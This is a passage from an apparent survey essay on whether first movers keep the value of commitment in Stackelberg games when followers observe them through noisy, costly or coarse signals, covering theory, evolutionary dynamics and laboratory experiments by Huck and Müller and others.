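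A central tool of the 1988 theory is Harsanyi's *tracing procedure*, which *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* also cites. Each player starts with a guess about what the other will do and finds the best response to it. The players then gradually give less weight to their initial guesses and more to each other's current plans, until the plans form an equilibrium. The running example shows how this can lead to a weak equilibrium even when a strict one is available. Suppose the error rate is 1% and each player is unsure whether the other has the pure equilibrium or the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium in mind.

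1. A leader in this position expects a responsiveness below one half, so C looks better to it. The follower's initial guess is therefore that the leader will play C.
2. A follower in this position does best to copy the signal unless it is almost certain that the leader has the pure equilibrium in mind. The leader's initial guess is therefore that the follower will very probably copy.
3. The leader's best response to its guess is S, and the follower's is to play C after either signal.
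4. Both now start to take account of each other's current plans. The follower switches to copying once it gives S a weight of more than 1%. The leader would abandon S only after giving the follower's current plan a weight of nearly one half, so the follower changes first.
5. The leader playing S and the follower copying then remain best responses until the follower gives S a weight of 99%. From there on both players randomize, and they end in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

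The follower changes first because, when it expects C, copying the signal instead of always playing C lowers its payoff by only 0.01. A small doubt is therefore enough to make it switch. The pure equilibrium is strict, but only barely so for the follower, and Oechssler and Schlag note that the difference between the follower's best and second-best plans vanishes as the noise goes to zero. At error rates above about 18%, however, the leader's first response is C, and the same procedure ends in the pure equilibrium.

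The outcome also depends on the initial guesses, since two players who both start certain of the pure equilibrium will stay there. The procedure is thus a proposal about how rational players would resolve their uncertainty, and someone can reject it without making a mistake in reasoning. Adolph and Wolfstetter call van Damme and Hurkens's selection principle "unusual" because it discards a strict equilibrium in favor of a weak one.

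Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer likewise complain that much of the work defending commitment either applies only to particular models or relies on specific selection criteria, which arbitrarily restrict beliefs about events that never happen in equilibrium. The complaint about selection criteria is fair here, but the point about beliefs has less force in Bagwell's model, where every signal can occur in equilibrium.

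Van Damme and Hurkens showed that noise need not destroy the value of commitment, which refutes the general form of Bagwell's claim. Their argument that players *should* expect the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is weaker, and researchers have since tested it with evolutionary models and laboratory experiments.

### When players make mistakes in carrying out their actions

The follower's doubt can come from players' mistakes as well as from deliberate randomizing. Adolph (1996), in *Commitment, Trembling Hand Imperfection and Observability in Games*, extended Bagwell's model so that players sometimes carry out a different action from the one they chose. Later accounts of the result conflict. Oechssler and Schlag report that these mistakes restore commitment, while Huck and Müller report that the only pure equilibrium approaches the simultaneous-move outcome as long as signal errors are rare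 compared with these mistakes.

The running example supports Oechssler and Schlag. Suppose that the leader, whatever it intends, does the opposite 2% of the time, and that the signal of its actual move is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader intends S, the probability of a c signal caused by a signal error is 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098, and the probability of one caused by a real C is 0.02 × 0.99, or 0.0198. A follower who sees c therefore thinks it about 67% likely that the leader played C, and stands firm. If the leader intends C, the same calculation applies to an s signal, so a follower who sees s thinks S about 67% likely and gives way.

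Copying the signal is thus the follower's best plan whatever the leader intends. The leader knows this, so it intends S and gets about 4.96. This pure equilibrium is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, because the follower's best plan no longer depends on what it expects the leader to intend. Small mistakes by the follower would slightly reduce the leader's payoff without changing this. As both kinds of error become rare, with signal errors always the rarer, the outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome. Huck and Müller's condition is therefore right, but they probably misstated the outcome that follows from it.

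If the leader's mistakes are rarer than signal errors, the follower ignores the signal in any pure equilibrium, and Bagwell's conclusion returns. The result depends on which error rate is larger, even when both are tiny. When the leader's mistakes are more common, both objections to the mixed equilibrium are removed, since neither player has to randomize and no competing strict equilibrium remains.

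It works only if the leader cannot eliminate its own mistakes and the signal is about the action instead of the intention. If a general's troops sometimes misunderstand orders, an enemy who already expects the order to hold a bridge learns nothing useful from intercepting it, because the order does not show whether the troops obeyed. A scout who reports whether troops are on the bridge can tell the enemy something new, but only if the scout makes fewer mistakes than the troops do.

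## Which imperfections do the damage

A scout can fail without misreporting anything. Fog may hide the bridge, so the scout comes back knowing he saw nothing. The trip may be so dangerous that the enemy has to decide whether a report is worth the risk. Or the scout may learn only roughly how many troops are there.

The errors discussed so far have been silent, meaning that a wrong reading looks just like a right one. With full-support noise, such errors rule out certain commitment in the running example. Other imperfections work differently, and some do the leader no harm.

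### Failures that the follower can recognize

Suppose the follower sees the leader's true action with probability *p* and otherwise gets a blank signal, from which it learns only that the observation failed. The leader does not know in advance which will happen. A follower who sees the action copies it, because copying is the best response to either action. The follower's expectations about the leader's action therefore affect its choice only when the signal is blank.

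If the follower expects S, it plays S after a blank. The leader then gets 5 from playing S and an average of 6 − 2*p* from playing C (4 if the follower sees the move and 6 if it doesn't). Committing to S is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when *p* is at least one half, and the leader gets the full 5.

Bagwell's argument fails here because the follower can never see C when the leader has played S, which is also why it fails when errors only go one way.

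If the follower expects C instead, it plays C after a blank. The leader gets 4 from C and 3 + 2*p* from S, so it switches to S when *p* is above one half. Mixed equilibria exist only when *p* is exactly one half, because blanks are equally common after both actions. Responsiveness is therefore always *p*, and the leader is indifferent only when it equals one half. Commitment is worth 1 to the leader when *p* is above one half and nothing when it is below, and each case has only one subgame perfect outcome.

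The threshold corresponds to the 25% limit for silent errors. Suppose that whenever an observation fails, someone flips a coin to decide whether to give the follower an s or a c. On average, half of these signals are right by chance, so a 2% failure rate produces a 1% error rate, and a 50% failure rate produces a 25% error rate. The coin doesn't change how often the follower observes the leader's move, but it hides which signals are worthless. At a 2% failure rate, the leader gets 5 for certain if failures are visible. If the coin hides them, the leader gets 4 in the pure equilibrium and 4.99 in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

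Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a similar game, in which committing lowers the leader's payoff by 3 if the follower gives way and by 2 if it stands firm. This game has two thresholds. The leader always commits if *p* is above three quarters and never commits if *p* is below two thirds. In between, it commits two thirds of the time, and its payoff rises from 6 to 7. The running example has a single threshold because committing lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does.

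The duopoly has no threshold. A leader whose output the follower sees with probability *p* produces 120/(3 − *p*) units, which is 40 when *p* is zero, 48 when it is one half and 60 when it is one. At one half, the leader earns 1,728, which is 64% of the way from the 1,600 it earns when the follower never sees its output to the 1,800 it earns when the follower always does. Müller, Spiegel and Güth, in *Noisy leadership*, also found that leaders in laboratory duopolies of this kind gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice.

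Adding a small silent error to the blanks brings back Bagwell's problem. Suppose the follower gets a reading 80% of the time and one reading in a thousand is wrong. Either action can now produce an s, a c or a blank, so a follower who is certain the leader chose S again ignores a c. In the only pure equilibrium, both players choose C.

The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium also returns. The leader plays S 99.9% of the time, and the follower gives way after every s, every blank and about 37% of c readings. The leader gets 4.999, so the error barely lowers its payoff if the players reach this equilibrium. But without the error they had no other equilibrium to reach, and now they may both end up choosing C.

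### When the follower has to pay to look

Observation often takes effort or money, such as hiring an auditor or simulating another agent's program. Suppose the follower can pay a cost *k* to see the leader's action perfectly, and otherwise sees nothing. The leader doesn't find out whether the follower looked.

If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it has no reason to pay to check, however small *k* is. It plays S without looking, so the leader does better by playing C. The only pure equilibrium is again for both players to choose C.

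For the follower to look, the leader must leave some doubt. Suppose that the leader plays S with probability 1 − *k*. The follower has three sensible options:

| Follower's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Play S without looking | 2(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 2 + *k* |
| Play C without looking | (1 − *k*) + 4*k* = 1 + 3*k* |
| Look, then copy | 2(1 − *k*) + 4*k* − *k* = 2 + *k* |

For the follower, looking and blindly playing S are equally good, and both beat blindly playing C as long as *k* is below one half. The follower is therefore willing to look half the time and blindly play S otherwise. The leader then gets 5 from S, because the follower plays S whether or not it looks. The leader gets 4 from C half the time and 6 the other half, which also averages 5. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

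The leader thus gets exactly 5 whenever looking costs less than one half. This is slightly more than it gets under silent errors, because a look never shows a false c. The follower spends *k*/2 on looking on average but still nets 2 + *k*, more than the 2 it would get if looking were free and automatic. The follower gains because a higher *k* forces the leader to play C more often.

As with silent errors, there is a mirror-image equilibrium. The leader plays S only with probability *k*, the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays C, and the leader gets 4. When *k* is above one half, the follower never looks, because knowing the leader's action is worth at most 0.5 to it, and that only when S and C are equally likely.

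Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, established both halves of this result for games with finitely many actions. Any cost of looking removes the value of commitment from the pure equilibria, but a mixed equilibrium fully preserves it if the cost is low enough. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that such a game resembles the one with blank signals, except that the follower, rather than chance, decides whether it sees the action. This is why the leader has to randomize. If chance showed the follower the action half the time, the leader could play S every time.

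A similar pattern appears when the first player has private information but sends the same message whatever that information is, so the second player would learn nothing by looking. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) shows that even when looking lowers the second player's payoff, many of these equilibria have another equilibrium nearby in which the second player sometimes looks and the first occasionally sends a different message. This holds if the original equilibrium has a non-zero *index*, a number from topology that identifies equilibria able to survive small changes in payoffs.

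### Why small costs are worse in standard economic models

The mixed equilibrium requires the leader to be indifferent between committing and not committing. This is easy to arrange with two actions but may be impossible with a continuous choice, such as how much to produce. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, prove this for contests in which two rivals spend effort to win a prize, for example by lobbying for opposing versions of a law. They add that the same reasoning applies to the standard duopoly.

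Suppose that the follower looks with probability *r*. It makes 60 − *q*/2 units if it sees that the leader made *q*, and some fixed amount *f* if it doesn't look. The leader's expected profit is

*q*(120 − *q* − *r*(60 − *q*/2) − (1 − *r*)*f*).

This curve has a single peak for any *r* and *f*, so one output is strictly better for the leader than all others. If the leader mixed between 45 and 60 units, it could earn more by producing an amount in between. It therefore chooses one output with certainty, the follower predicts it and doesn't pay to look, and both firms make 40 units. No equilibrium of any kind preserves the leader's advantage, even if looking costs a fraction of a cent.

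This result barely changes when firms must make whole units, as real firms do. The leader can then be indifferent only between two neighboring outputs, such as 59 and 60. In this duopoly, knowing the leader's exact output is worth a quarter of its variance to the follower, so that knowledge is worth at most 1/16 when the leader mixes between neighbors. Any cost of learning the output above about 0.06 therefore removes the leader's advantage, in a market where the follower earns at least 900. Várdy's condition that the cost be low enough is very hard to meet when the leader has many similar actions to choose from, though it is easy to meet when there are only two very different ones.

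This explains why *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment loses its value in so many standard games, including the Stackelberg duopoly and markets where firms with differentiated products compete on price. Economists usually give players continuous choices and payoffs with a single peak because such models are easy to solve, but these features also prevent the leader from mixing. In the contests, letting the rivals choose when to act doesn't restore the value of commitment either. Even if each can see for free whether the other has moved, neither will pay to learn how much effort the other made.

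However, the leader can keep its advantage if luck outside its control makes the result of its effort unpredictable. Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments, where the follower can pay to see what the leader achieved but not how hard it tried. A long jumper may know how much effort a rival will make but not how far the rival will jump. Seeing the distance is therefore worth a small cost, and the leader keeps the whole value of commitment even though it plays a pure strategy. The same effect occurs in the example of troops who misunderstand orders.

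*The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment also regains its value when the leader is imperfectly rational, as in a *quantal-response equilibrium*, where players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. The follower can't be certain what such a leader will do, so observing the leader's action is informative.

Pelosse, in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds another case in which the leader can keep an advantage. Unlike Morgan and Várdy's follower, who sees everything or nothing, Pelosse's can choose how accurate a signal to buy, though perfect accuracy is infinitely expensive. The leader still has no advantage in pure equilibria. But if accuracy is cheap enough and the leader is the favorite to win, there is a mixed equilibrium in which the leader does even better than under perfect observation.

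This result depends on an unusual signal. When the leader randomizes, the false readings are drawn from the leader's own mixed strategy. An ordinary measuring instrument could not produce such errors, because they would have to match probabilities that only the leader knows. Pelosse attributes the contrast with Morgan and Várdy to the finer signal, but the assumption about errors may matter just as much. The result is therefore a weak reason to expect that letting followers buy partial information will restore the value of commitment in practice.

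### Seeing roughly what the leader did

In the running example, a reading cannot be slightly wrong because S and C are the only actions. In the duopoly, the follower may always misjudge the leader's output, but only by a little. As noted earlier, the leader then keeps nearly its full Stackelberg profit if the follower's replies make sense given its reading, but it must randomize to do so.

Suppose that the follower's reading is never more than 2 units off. If the leader makes 60 units, the reading lies between 58 and 62, and the follower knows that the true output was between 56 and 64. Its best response to any belief within this range is to make between 28 and 32 units. The leader can therefore secure at least 60 × 28 = 1,680 by making 60 units, so it cannot earn less in any equilibrium where the follower always best-responds to a belief consistent with its reading.

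Greinecker and colleagues make a general argument of this kind and also prove that such equilibria exist. In this example, the guaranteed profit is 1,800 minus 60 for each unit of possible error, so the guarantee stops being useful once errors can exceed about 3.3 units.

The size of the largest possible error can therefore matter more than how often errors occur. The leader is guaranteed to keep most of its advantage if every reading is slightly wrong, but is not guaranteed any of it if readings are exact except for a very large error once in a billion observations. In the second case, a follower who expects 40 units can attribute any other reading to the rare error.

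Observation can also be accurate but coarse. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a follower who learns only which of several sets contains the leader's action. They assume that the follower expects the leader to have chosen the action in that set that is best for the leader, given the follower's reply. The game then has the same outcomes as one in which the leader can publicly commit to a set but not to a particular action within it.

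Very coarse information can be enough to preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower in the duopoly learns only whether the leader made at least 60 units. If the answer is yes, the follower infers that the leader made exactly 60, because the leader would prefer to make fewer and has no reason to make more. The follower makes 30, and the leader earns the full 1,800. If the answer is no, both firms make 40 and the leader earns 1,600. So the leader makes 60 units in a pure equilibrium. Any cutoff between 40 and 80 would give the leader some advantage, and a cutoff of 50 or 70 would let it earn 1,750.

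Unlike a slightly blurred measurement, the cutoff supports a pure equilibrium, because any cut in the leader's output from 60 changes the answer.

Bizzotto and colleagues show that when the sets are separate intervals, like these, the leader earns at least as much as in the worst simultaneous-move outcome and at most the Stackelberg payoff. With other sets, the leader can do worse than if the follower saw nothing. In one example, one set contains moderately low outputs and the other contains very low and high ones. If the follower learns that the output is in the second set, it may conclude that the leader produced very little, and so produce a lot. The leader avoids this by choosing from the first set, and earns about a third less than it would if both firms moved simultaneously.

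Such a bad outcome is possible when each firm reacts strongly to the other's output. Given some regularity assumptions, it is enough that the slopes of the two firms' best responses multiply to more than one half. The product is 0.69 in that example but only 0.25 in the duopoly used here, where, by Bizzotto and colleagues' criterion, no way of dividing up the outputs can push the leader below 1,600.

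### What to want from a verification method

What a verification method can prove matters to someone who wants to commit. In the running example, suppose a method produces conclusive evidence more than half the time when there is something it can prove, and otherwise produces nothing.

| What the method can prove | Can the leader commit to S for certain? | Is both playing C also an equilibrium? |
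|---|---|---|
| Both S and C | Yes | No |
| Only C | Yes | Yes |
| Only S | No | No |
| Neither (silent errors) | No | Yes |

Proof that the leader played C makes it possible to commit with certainty. Proof of S protects the leader against a follower who expected C and would otherwise not believe that the leader had played S.

A method that can prove only S has a less obvious weakness. A follower who is sure the leader has played S will attribute missing proof to bad luck, so the leader can play C undetected. The leader therefore has to randomize, and its payoff is 6 − 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that playing S produces proof. When *p* is 90%, the payoff is about 4.89.

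False alarms and missed violations thus have different effects. In this game, the leader can commit for certain if the method never raises a false alarm, even if it misses 40% of violations. The leader cannot do so if the method catches every violation but raises a false alarm one time in a thousand, although the leader loses very little if both players settle on the mixed equilibrium. At the earlier, higher cost of committing, 1.8 instead of 1, a method without false alarms would have to catch at least 90% of violations for the leader to commit for certain.

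The value of commitment also depends on who decides whether the follower observes the leader's action. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment keeps its value if the follower either has to observe the action, at least some of the time, or has a reason to want to. A leader should therefore prefer automatic inspections at a known rate to ones that the follower must choose and pay for. If the follower must choose, the leader is better off offering evidence of results, which remain uncertain, than evidence of effort, which the follower thinks it can predict.

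The follower may be worse off when it can see the leader's action. In the running example, it gets 2 when it sees the action and 4 when both players know that it can't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, following the game theorist Abraham Neyman, trace this loss to the leader's knowledge that the follower is informed, rather than to the information itself. If the leader's beliefs stay fixed, seeing the action never hurts the follower. The follower would therefore like to see the action while the leader believes that it can't, but the leader wants the method of observation to be public. Their interests coincide only when the commitment benefits both, as when a country lets inspectors in so that its neighbor can safely disarm too.

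## Which equilibrium people and populations reach

When silent errors are rare, the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage in only one of the running example's three equilibria, so the value of commitment depends on which one the players reach. Arguments about ideally rational players have not settled which one that is, so economists have studied how populations of less careful players adjust over time and what students do when they play for money.

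### How a population adjusts

Oechssler and Schlag consider a large group of leaders and a large group of followers who meet at random and gradually change their strategies. Their game has the same payoff differences as the running example, so the results below apply to both.

Suppose first that strategies spread according to their payoffs, as when people imitate others who seem successful. The best-known model of this is the *replicator dynamic*, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the group's average payoff. With any noise, the pure equilibrium, where leaders play C and followers always play C, is then *asymptotically stable*, meaning that a population that starts close enough to it ends up there. Oechssler and Schlag prove that this equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to it, doesn't vanish as errors become rarer.

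To see why, suppose the error rate is 1%, 5% of leaders play S, 5% of followers copy the signal and all other followers always play C. Copying earns a follower 0.04 more than always playing C, so it spreads, but very slowly. Playing S earns a leader about 0.9 less than playing C, so S disappears quickly. By the time only 1% of leaders play S, the share of followers who copy has risen only from 5% to 5.1%, and from then on copying earns less than always playing C. A better signal would hardly help, because the small share of leaders who play S limits the gain from copying.

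The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is less stable under imitation. When nearly all leaders commit, followers drift toward always playing S. Leaders then drift to C, followers go back to copying, and leaders return to S. In the replicator dynamic, the shares of players using each strategy circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. In a variant used by biologists, which divides growth rates by the group's average payoff, the shares spiral in to the equilibrium.

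Suppose that each group has only *N* members, who move toward strategies that do at least as well as their own and occasionally pick one at random. If *N* is greater than 1/ε, the population spends almost all its time at the pure equilibrium as random choices become rare. A single leader who tries S there makes up 1/*N* of all leaders, and followers gain by copying the signal only if this share is greater than the error rate. In a large group it is not, so followers keep ignoring the signal and the leader goes back to C. Leaving the pure equilibrium therefore takes at least two random choices at about the same time, whereas one is enough to start a move away from anywhere else. With a 1% error rate, this result holds for more than 100 leaders and 100 followers. In smaller groups, the outcome depends on how people adjust.

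The leader's advantage survives much better if players respond to small differences in payoff as readily as to large ones. In the *continuous best-response dynamic*, a small fraction of each group reconsiders at every moment and switches to whatever is best against the other group's current behavior. In the example with 5% of each group, every follower who reconsiders starts copying, even though doing so gains only 0.04. By the time the share of leaders who play S has fallen to about 2.6%, more than half of the followers are copying. S then becomes the better choice for leaders, and its share recovers.

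At a 1% error rate, this process leads to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium whenever more than about 2% of leaders play S at the start. The pure equilibrium is still asymptotically stable, but the set of starting points that lead to it shrinks to nothing as errors become rarer. Oechssler and Schlag consider the assumptions behind this process somewhat unrealistic, because anyone who reconsiders their strategy must know exactly how many people in the other group are using each strategy, which nobody can learn from a limited number of encounters. They conclude that the pure equilibrium is a serious prediction under noise, and often the only one.

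A leader's advantage is more likely to last when followers accurately track what leaders do than when they imitate one another. Whether it lasts also depends on where the population starts, which we can learn only by observing real people.

### Students with envelopes and numbered chips

Huck and Müller ran the standard experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

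| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A difference of 1 in the running example corresponds to 1.60 marks here. No outcome pays both players the same amount, and the payoffs are about as unequal in the Stackelberg outcome as in the simultaneous-move outcome. Huck and Müller chose the payoffs this way so that concerns about fairness would not drive the results.

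The experiment had three treatments, with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%, and 40 economics undergraduates in each. Half were leaders and half were followers, and they kept these roles for five rounds without meeting the same person twice. In the noisy treatments, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The experimenters wrote the wrong signal on the outside of the envelope if the leader drew chip 100 in the 1% treatment, or any chip from 91 to 100 in the 10% treatment. The follower read the signal, chose a reply and then opened the envelope to see the leader's actual choice. Because behavior was still changing after five rounds at 10%, another 22 students played ten rounds at that error rate.

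| Error rate | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Both played S, all rounds | Both played C, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 70% | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 65% | 95% | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 35% | 70% | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 27% | 82% | 61% | 24% |

Players did not converge to the pure equilibrium, which would have pushed the last column toward 100% wherever there was noise. Leaders learned to commit, and followers did not learn to ignore the signal. By Huck and Müller's count, followers who received the signal s replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). Followers who saw that the leader had actually played S replied with C 10.4% of the time. The signal s therefore helped a leader as much as having S observed directly.

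These results refute the prediction that people who gain experience with a slightly noisy signal will end up at the simultaneous-move outcome. They don't affect Bagwell's theorem itself, which identifies only the pure-strategy equilibria.

Inexperienced leaders behaved somewhat as that forecast implies. At the 10% error rate, only 10 of 31 leaders chose S in the first round. They held back even though their followers responded to the signal, giving way after 11 of the 13 s signals they received. In the ten-round session, two leaders chose C almost every time and said afterwards that they found it less risky because it avoided the lowest payoff of 1.60 marks.

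The evolutionary results are compatible with this. Most followers copied the signal from the start, so the students never came near a state in which everyone ignored it. With 20 leaders, 20 followers and a 10% error rate, *N* is greater than 1/ε, so the pure equilibrium should prevail in the very long run, but five or ten rounds are too few to test that.

In the table, leaders committed more often with a 1% error rate than with no errors, but probably not because noise helped them. Without noise, the students passed simple decision sheets back and forth, and Huck and Müller think they got bored. Only three of the 23 choices of C in that treatment followed a bad experience with S. The envelopes and chips seem to have kept students in the other treatments interested.

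Huck and Müller's 2000 article covers four versions of the game, each with a different signal quality. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the article as finding that play converges to the simultaneous-move outcome only when the noise is high. Play didn't converge to it at 10% noise, so the summary presumably refers to a noisier version. That would fit the theory, because Huck and Müller's game has the same 25% limit as the running example.

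Followers' knowledge of who moved first might also have helped the leaders. In some experiments, people have deferred to an earlier mover even when they learned nothing about the move. Huck and Müller raised this possibility themselves, and Müller (1999) investigated it in a further experiment, reported in *The quality of the signal matters*. The paper concluded that the accuracy of the signal, not knowledge of the timing, had produced the original results.

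### Did they reach the mixed equilibrium?

Huck and Müller suggest that experienced students may have been playing the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In the last round, 95% of leaders played S at the 1% error rate, and 82% did so in the ten-round session at the 10% error rate. With so few leaders, these figures are statistically indistinguishable from the 99% and 90% expected in that equilibrium.

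The equilibrium's more distinctive prediction is that followers who receive the signal c give way 49% of the time at a 1% error rate and 37.5% of the time at 10%. But c signals become rare as leaders learn to commit. The last rounds of those two sessions produced only five, one in the first and four in the second, which is too few to test the prediction well.

Over all rounds of the three noisy sessions, followers gave way after 14 of 102 c signals, far less often than the equilibrium requires. This is not decisive either, because many of these signals came from early rounds, when leaders often played C. Of the 102 signals, 92 were correct, so standing firm was usually the right reply. In a mixed equilibrium, leaders should be indifferent between S and C, but those who played S earned more. At the 1% error rate, they earned 4.45 marks on average, while those who played C earned 3.95. In the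 five-round session at 10%, the averages were 4.55 and 3.79.

In Huck and Müller's simpler account, the followers took the signal to be the leader's action and replied to that, and the leaders noticed and committed. Even a follower who had worked everything out would have copied the signal, because leaders played C more often than the signals were wrong. When the error rate was 1%, one leader in 20 (5%) played C in the last round. When it was 10%, 18% did in the last three rounds of the ten-round session.

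Even if every leader had played S, the students would have had little chance to discover that copying was a mistake. At a 1% error rate, copying would have cost a follower 1.6 pfennigs per round on average, and the follower would have seen a false c once in a hundred rounds.

A third possibility is that people usually but not always choose the better reply. In a quantal-response equilibrium, the chance of choosing an action depends on how much better it is than the alternative, and each player allows for the other's mistakes. This kind of equilibrium restores the value of commitment in *The Fragility of Commitment*, and it can also preserve that value when signals are noisy.

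The usual version has one parameter, λ. If one action is worth *d* more than another, the player is *e*^(λ*d*) times as likely to choose it. In the running example with λ = 5, a player picks an action that is better by 1 about 99.3% of the time, but one that is better by 0.1 only 62% of the time. At a 1% error rate, there is only one quantal-response equilibrium. The leader plays S 97.6% of the time, and followers give way after 99% of s signals and 11% of c signals. Neither side needs to be indifferent. At λ = 7, where players are more precise, an equilibrium in which commitment fails reappears, with leaders playing S about once in a thousand times.

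The table compares these accounts with the ten-round session at a 10% error rate. The value λ = 3 was chosen to fit the data.

| | Leader plays S | Follower gives way after s | Follower gives way after c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy Stackelberg equilibrium | 90% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Followers always trust the signal, and leaders know it | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Quantal response, λ = 3 | 69% | 94% | 14% |
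| Students, all ten rounds | 71% | 93% | 8% |
| Students, last three rounds | 82% | 100% | 12.5% |

Only the pure equilibrium is clearly wrong. Quantal response comes close to the ten-round average, but it has a fitted parameter, which makes a close match easier, and behavior was changing over those ten rounds. The last figure in the table comes from one follower out of eight. If followers gave way with the equilibrium probability of 37.5%, eight c signals would produce at most one such reply about one time in seven.

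Huck and Müller saw the problem but decided against asking every follower in advance for a reply to each signal, which would have produced many more observations after c. They did so because people may answer differently when they plan for both signals than when they face one. A better test would use an error rate of about 10% and many more rounds, so that followers would see many false c signals and lose noticeable amounts by believing them.

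Charging for observation also helps distinguish the explanations, because followers must decide to buy a signal before they can trust it. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) reports a laboratory test of this version of the game. In the mixed equilibrium of the running example, followers look half the time however small the cost is, whereas under quantal response they look less often as the cost rises.

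### When followers resent the commitment

Leaders do less well in games with more than two actions, even when followers see everything. In *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, a survey of duopoly experiments, Hildenbrand (2010) finds that the Stackelberg prediction is nearly perfect in noisy games with two actions per player. It fails in the experiment by Güth, Müller and Spiegel, where each firm chose among 20 outputs and the follower saw either the leader's output or nothing. Leaders there benefited from being seen more often, but the results otherwise resembled those of ordinary laboratory duopolies, where outcomes close to the Stackelberg prediction are rare.

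In one of the perfect-observation experiments that Hildenbrand describes, Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann had 134 students play duopolies in which the price was 30 minus total output and each unit cost 6. In theory, if the firms choose simultaneously, each should make 8 units and earn 64. If one firm chooses first, it should make 12 units and earn 72, leaving the follower with 6 units and a profit of 36. When students met a new partner each round, leaders mostly made fewer than 12 units and followers typically made more than the theory predicts.

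The follower can punish a greedy leader cheaply in this game. If the leader makes 12 units and the follower makes 8 instead of 6, the follower's profit falls by only 4, from 36 to 32, while the leader's falls by 24, from 72 to 48. The leader would have been better off making 8 units. In Huck and Müller's game, punishing a leader who plays S costs the follower 1.60 marks out of 2.40, and the leader loses only twice as much. A few followers still did it, including one in the treatment without noise who kept it up from the second round to the end.

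Followers behave differently when the leader's commitment helps them. If two firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, a leader that commits to a high price lets the follower charge more, and both earn more than if they had set prices simultaneously. Hildenbrand reports that Kübler and Müller tested this with 120 students. Among those who met new partners each round, the median prices in the last five rounds matched the Stackelberg prediction.

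Fischer and colleagues measured how much the chance of being observed matters when players' interests are directly opposed. Two players divided 100 points. The first stated a demand. With a probability known to both, the second player saw this demand and could accept or reject it. Otherwise, the second player learned only that the first had made a demand, and then stated one too. If the demands added up to more than 100, both players got nothing. Sixty participants, most of them students, played 60 rounds each, and the probability of observation varied from round to round.

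| Chance that the second player sees the demand | Predicted demand | Average demand | Rejections when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0 of 39 |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1 of 112 |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 38 of 336 |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 90 of 407 |

The game has many equilibria, so the predictions rely on *risk dominance*, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book that favors the equilibrium that is less risky to play. First movers asked for more when second movers were more likely to see the demand, but the average demand rose by only about 8 points between the lowest and highest probabilities, instead of the predicted 38. At the highest probability, second movers rejected 22% of the demands they saw, even though these were modest. In this game, second movers' reluctance to accept an unequal share limited what first movers could gain much more than imperfect observation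 did.

### Observers with more skill and more at stake

Huck and Müller recruited students who had covered Nash equilibrium and backward induction in a course, so simple ignorance of game theory does not explain why followers trusted the signals. But each student earned only about 25 marks and faced at most ten opponents. A company that screens thousands of suppliers has better data and a stronger reason to look into small losses. If nearly all suppliers kept their commitments, the company would learn to ignore most bad reports.

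This would not necessarily lead to the pure equilibrium. If more suppliers then broke their commitments, a company that kept good records would notice and start acting on the reports again. Its behavior would be closer to the best-response dynamic than to imitation, so it would favor the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. The students may have been about to face the same pressure. In the final round of the ten-round session, two of the four c signals were false, yet three of the four followers who received one stood firm.

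A sophisticated observer who meets a leader only once has no such record to consult. The closest evidence is the students' first round, when followers mostly believed the signal and many leaders at the 10% error rate were afraid to rely on it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument that real observers nearly always have some doubt also applies here, since it doesn't require the players to be in equilibrium. Such doubt is plausible between strangers but less so between parties who can predict each other almost perfectly, a case that no experiment with students tests.

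## Leaders whose type is unknown, and reputation

In a pure equilibrium, Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because it is already certain of what the leader will do. The follower cannot be that certain if leaders differ in ways it cannot see. Game theorists call each possible kind of leader a *type*. A *commitment type* is a leader bound to one action whatever the incentives, and a few such leaders can be enough to make the signal worth following.

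### A few bound leaders in the running example

Suppose some leaders can only play S, some can only play C, and the rest are free to choose. The follower knows how common each type is but not which one it faces. As before, the follower does best to copy the signal if its initial probabilities for S and C are each above the error rate.

When the error rate is 1% and 2% of leaders are bound to C, there is a pure equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome, in which every free leader plays S. A follower who sees c thinks it about 67% likely that the leader played C, and stands firm. A free leader then expects 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it plays S. The leaders bound to C have the same effect as the mistakes discussed earlier, because the follower doesn't care why a leader plays C.

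Suppose 2% of leaders are bound to S and every free leader plays C. A follower who sees s then believes there is about a 67% chance that the leader played S, and gives way. Free leaders would then rather play S, so they cannot all play C in equilibrium.

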